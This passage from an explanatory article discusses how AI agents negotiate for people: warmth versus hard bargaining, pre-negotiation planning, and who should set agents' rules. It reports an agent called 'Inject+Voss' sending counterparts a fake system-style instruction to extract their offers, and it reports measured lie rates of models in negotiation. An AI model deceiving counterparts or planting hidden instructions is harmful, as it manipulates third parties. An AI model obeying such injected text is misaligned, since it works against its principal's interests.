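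A warm manner therefore doesn't require free concessions. The seller in the opening example can sympathise with the buyer's worries about repair bills and still charge $1,000 for the warranty. A negotiator can be hard about the terms without being hostile, which helps reconcile the competition's results with the 34 studies pooled by Hüffmeier and colleagues, in which hard bargaining brought better economic results. In Keluskar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a single prompt made agents both selfish and harsh, and they almost never reached a deal.

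The competition doesn't show how much warmth helps by itself, because each entrant designed a whole agent and the warm agents may have differed from the cold ones in other ways. The penalty for ruthlessness also depends on the counterpart. An agent that leaves a profitable deal because the other side is rude loses money for its principal, so developers may eventually train agents to ignore rudeness.

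The overall winner, "NegoMate", offers some support for the planning explanation. Before each negotiation, it analysed its role and goals, worked out how much each term mattered and set the point at which it would walk away. Cosentino and colleagues' template instead called for one trade at a time and left the agent to work out its values during the negotiation. Giving the same agent this preparation in only half its negotiations would test whether the preparation improved its results.

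Some successful tactics were dishonest. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. It promised that it would not see the answers, then used them to claim value. A counterpart that falls for this loses the benefit of any instruction from its principal to hold firm.

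Strong negotiators also lie in ordinary conversation. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues measured lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models had rates in the single digits or low teens. A principal who asks only for the best possible terms may get an agent that lies to obtain them, though GPT-6 Astra's record in the vending simulation shows that lying isn't necessary for good results.

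### Who decides how hard an agent bargains?

Anthropic is preparing rules on how its agents should negotiate, according to Clubic, a French technology site that relayed a Financial Times report in October 2026. The report relies on two unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company has reportedly consulted law firms about how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. It wants to know when an agent should go back to its user during a negotiation, and how wary it should be of the other side's AI without becoming paranoid. It has also considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

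Such a document would resemble a mandate in French law, which gives one person the power to act for another within fixed limits. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the law doesn't apply to it directly, but the idea suits the problem of uncompensated concessions. The owner of the car could authorise the agent to include the warranty for at least $750, and require it to check back before giving anything away to save the sale. Someone who would rather be seen as nice than as a haggler, like one participant in Anthropic's employee market, could allow free concessions up to a certain amount.

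The principal has the best claim to make these choices, because the principal's money is at stake. The developer has a better claim than the principal to decide how the agent treats the counterpart, who never agreed to the agent's instructions. Rules against lying and hidden instructions protect people on both sides and still let an agent ask a high price and refuse to lower it.

A rule requiring agents to go easy on the other side would be harder to justify. If one developer adopted it alone, its users would lose what the other side gained. If several developers adopted it together, fewer negotiations might fail, as in the example with tough and flexible agents. But a shared policy on how hard to bargain could look like price coordination. According to Clubic, France's competition authority has already reported firms' fears of collusion if agents negotiate prices with each other.

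Written instructions may also give principals less control than they seem to. In Anthropic's book swap, according to Clubic, telling an agent to be ruthless instead of cooperative gained it only 0.02 points, while using Opus instead of Haiku gained 0.12. If that holds in other markets, how well an agent bargains depends largely on the choice of model, and some of the most capable agents are available only to paying subscribers. Vaccaro sees such agents as an opportunity for people who could never afford a negotiator, but warns that they could widen inequalities in bargaining power if the wealthy get the best ones first.
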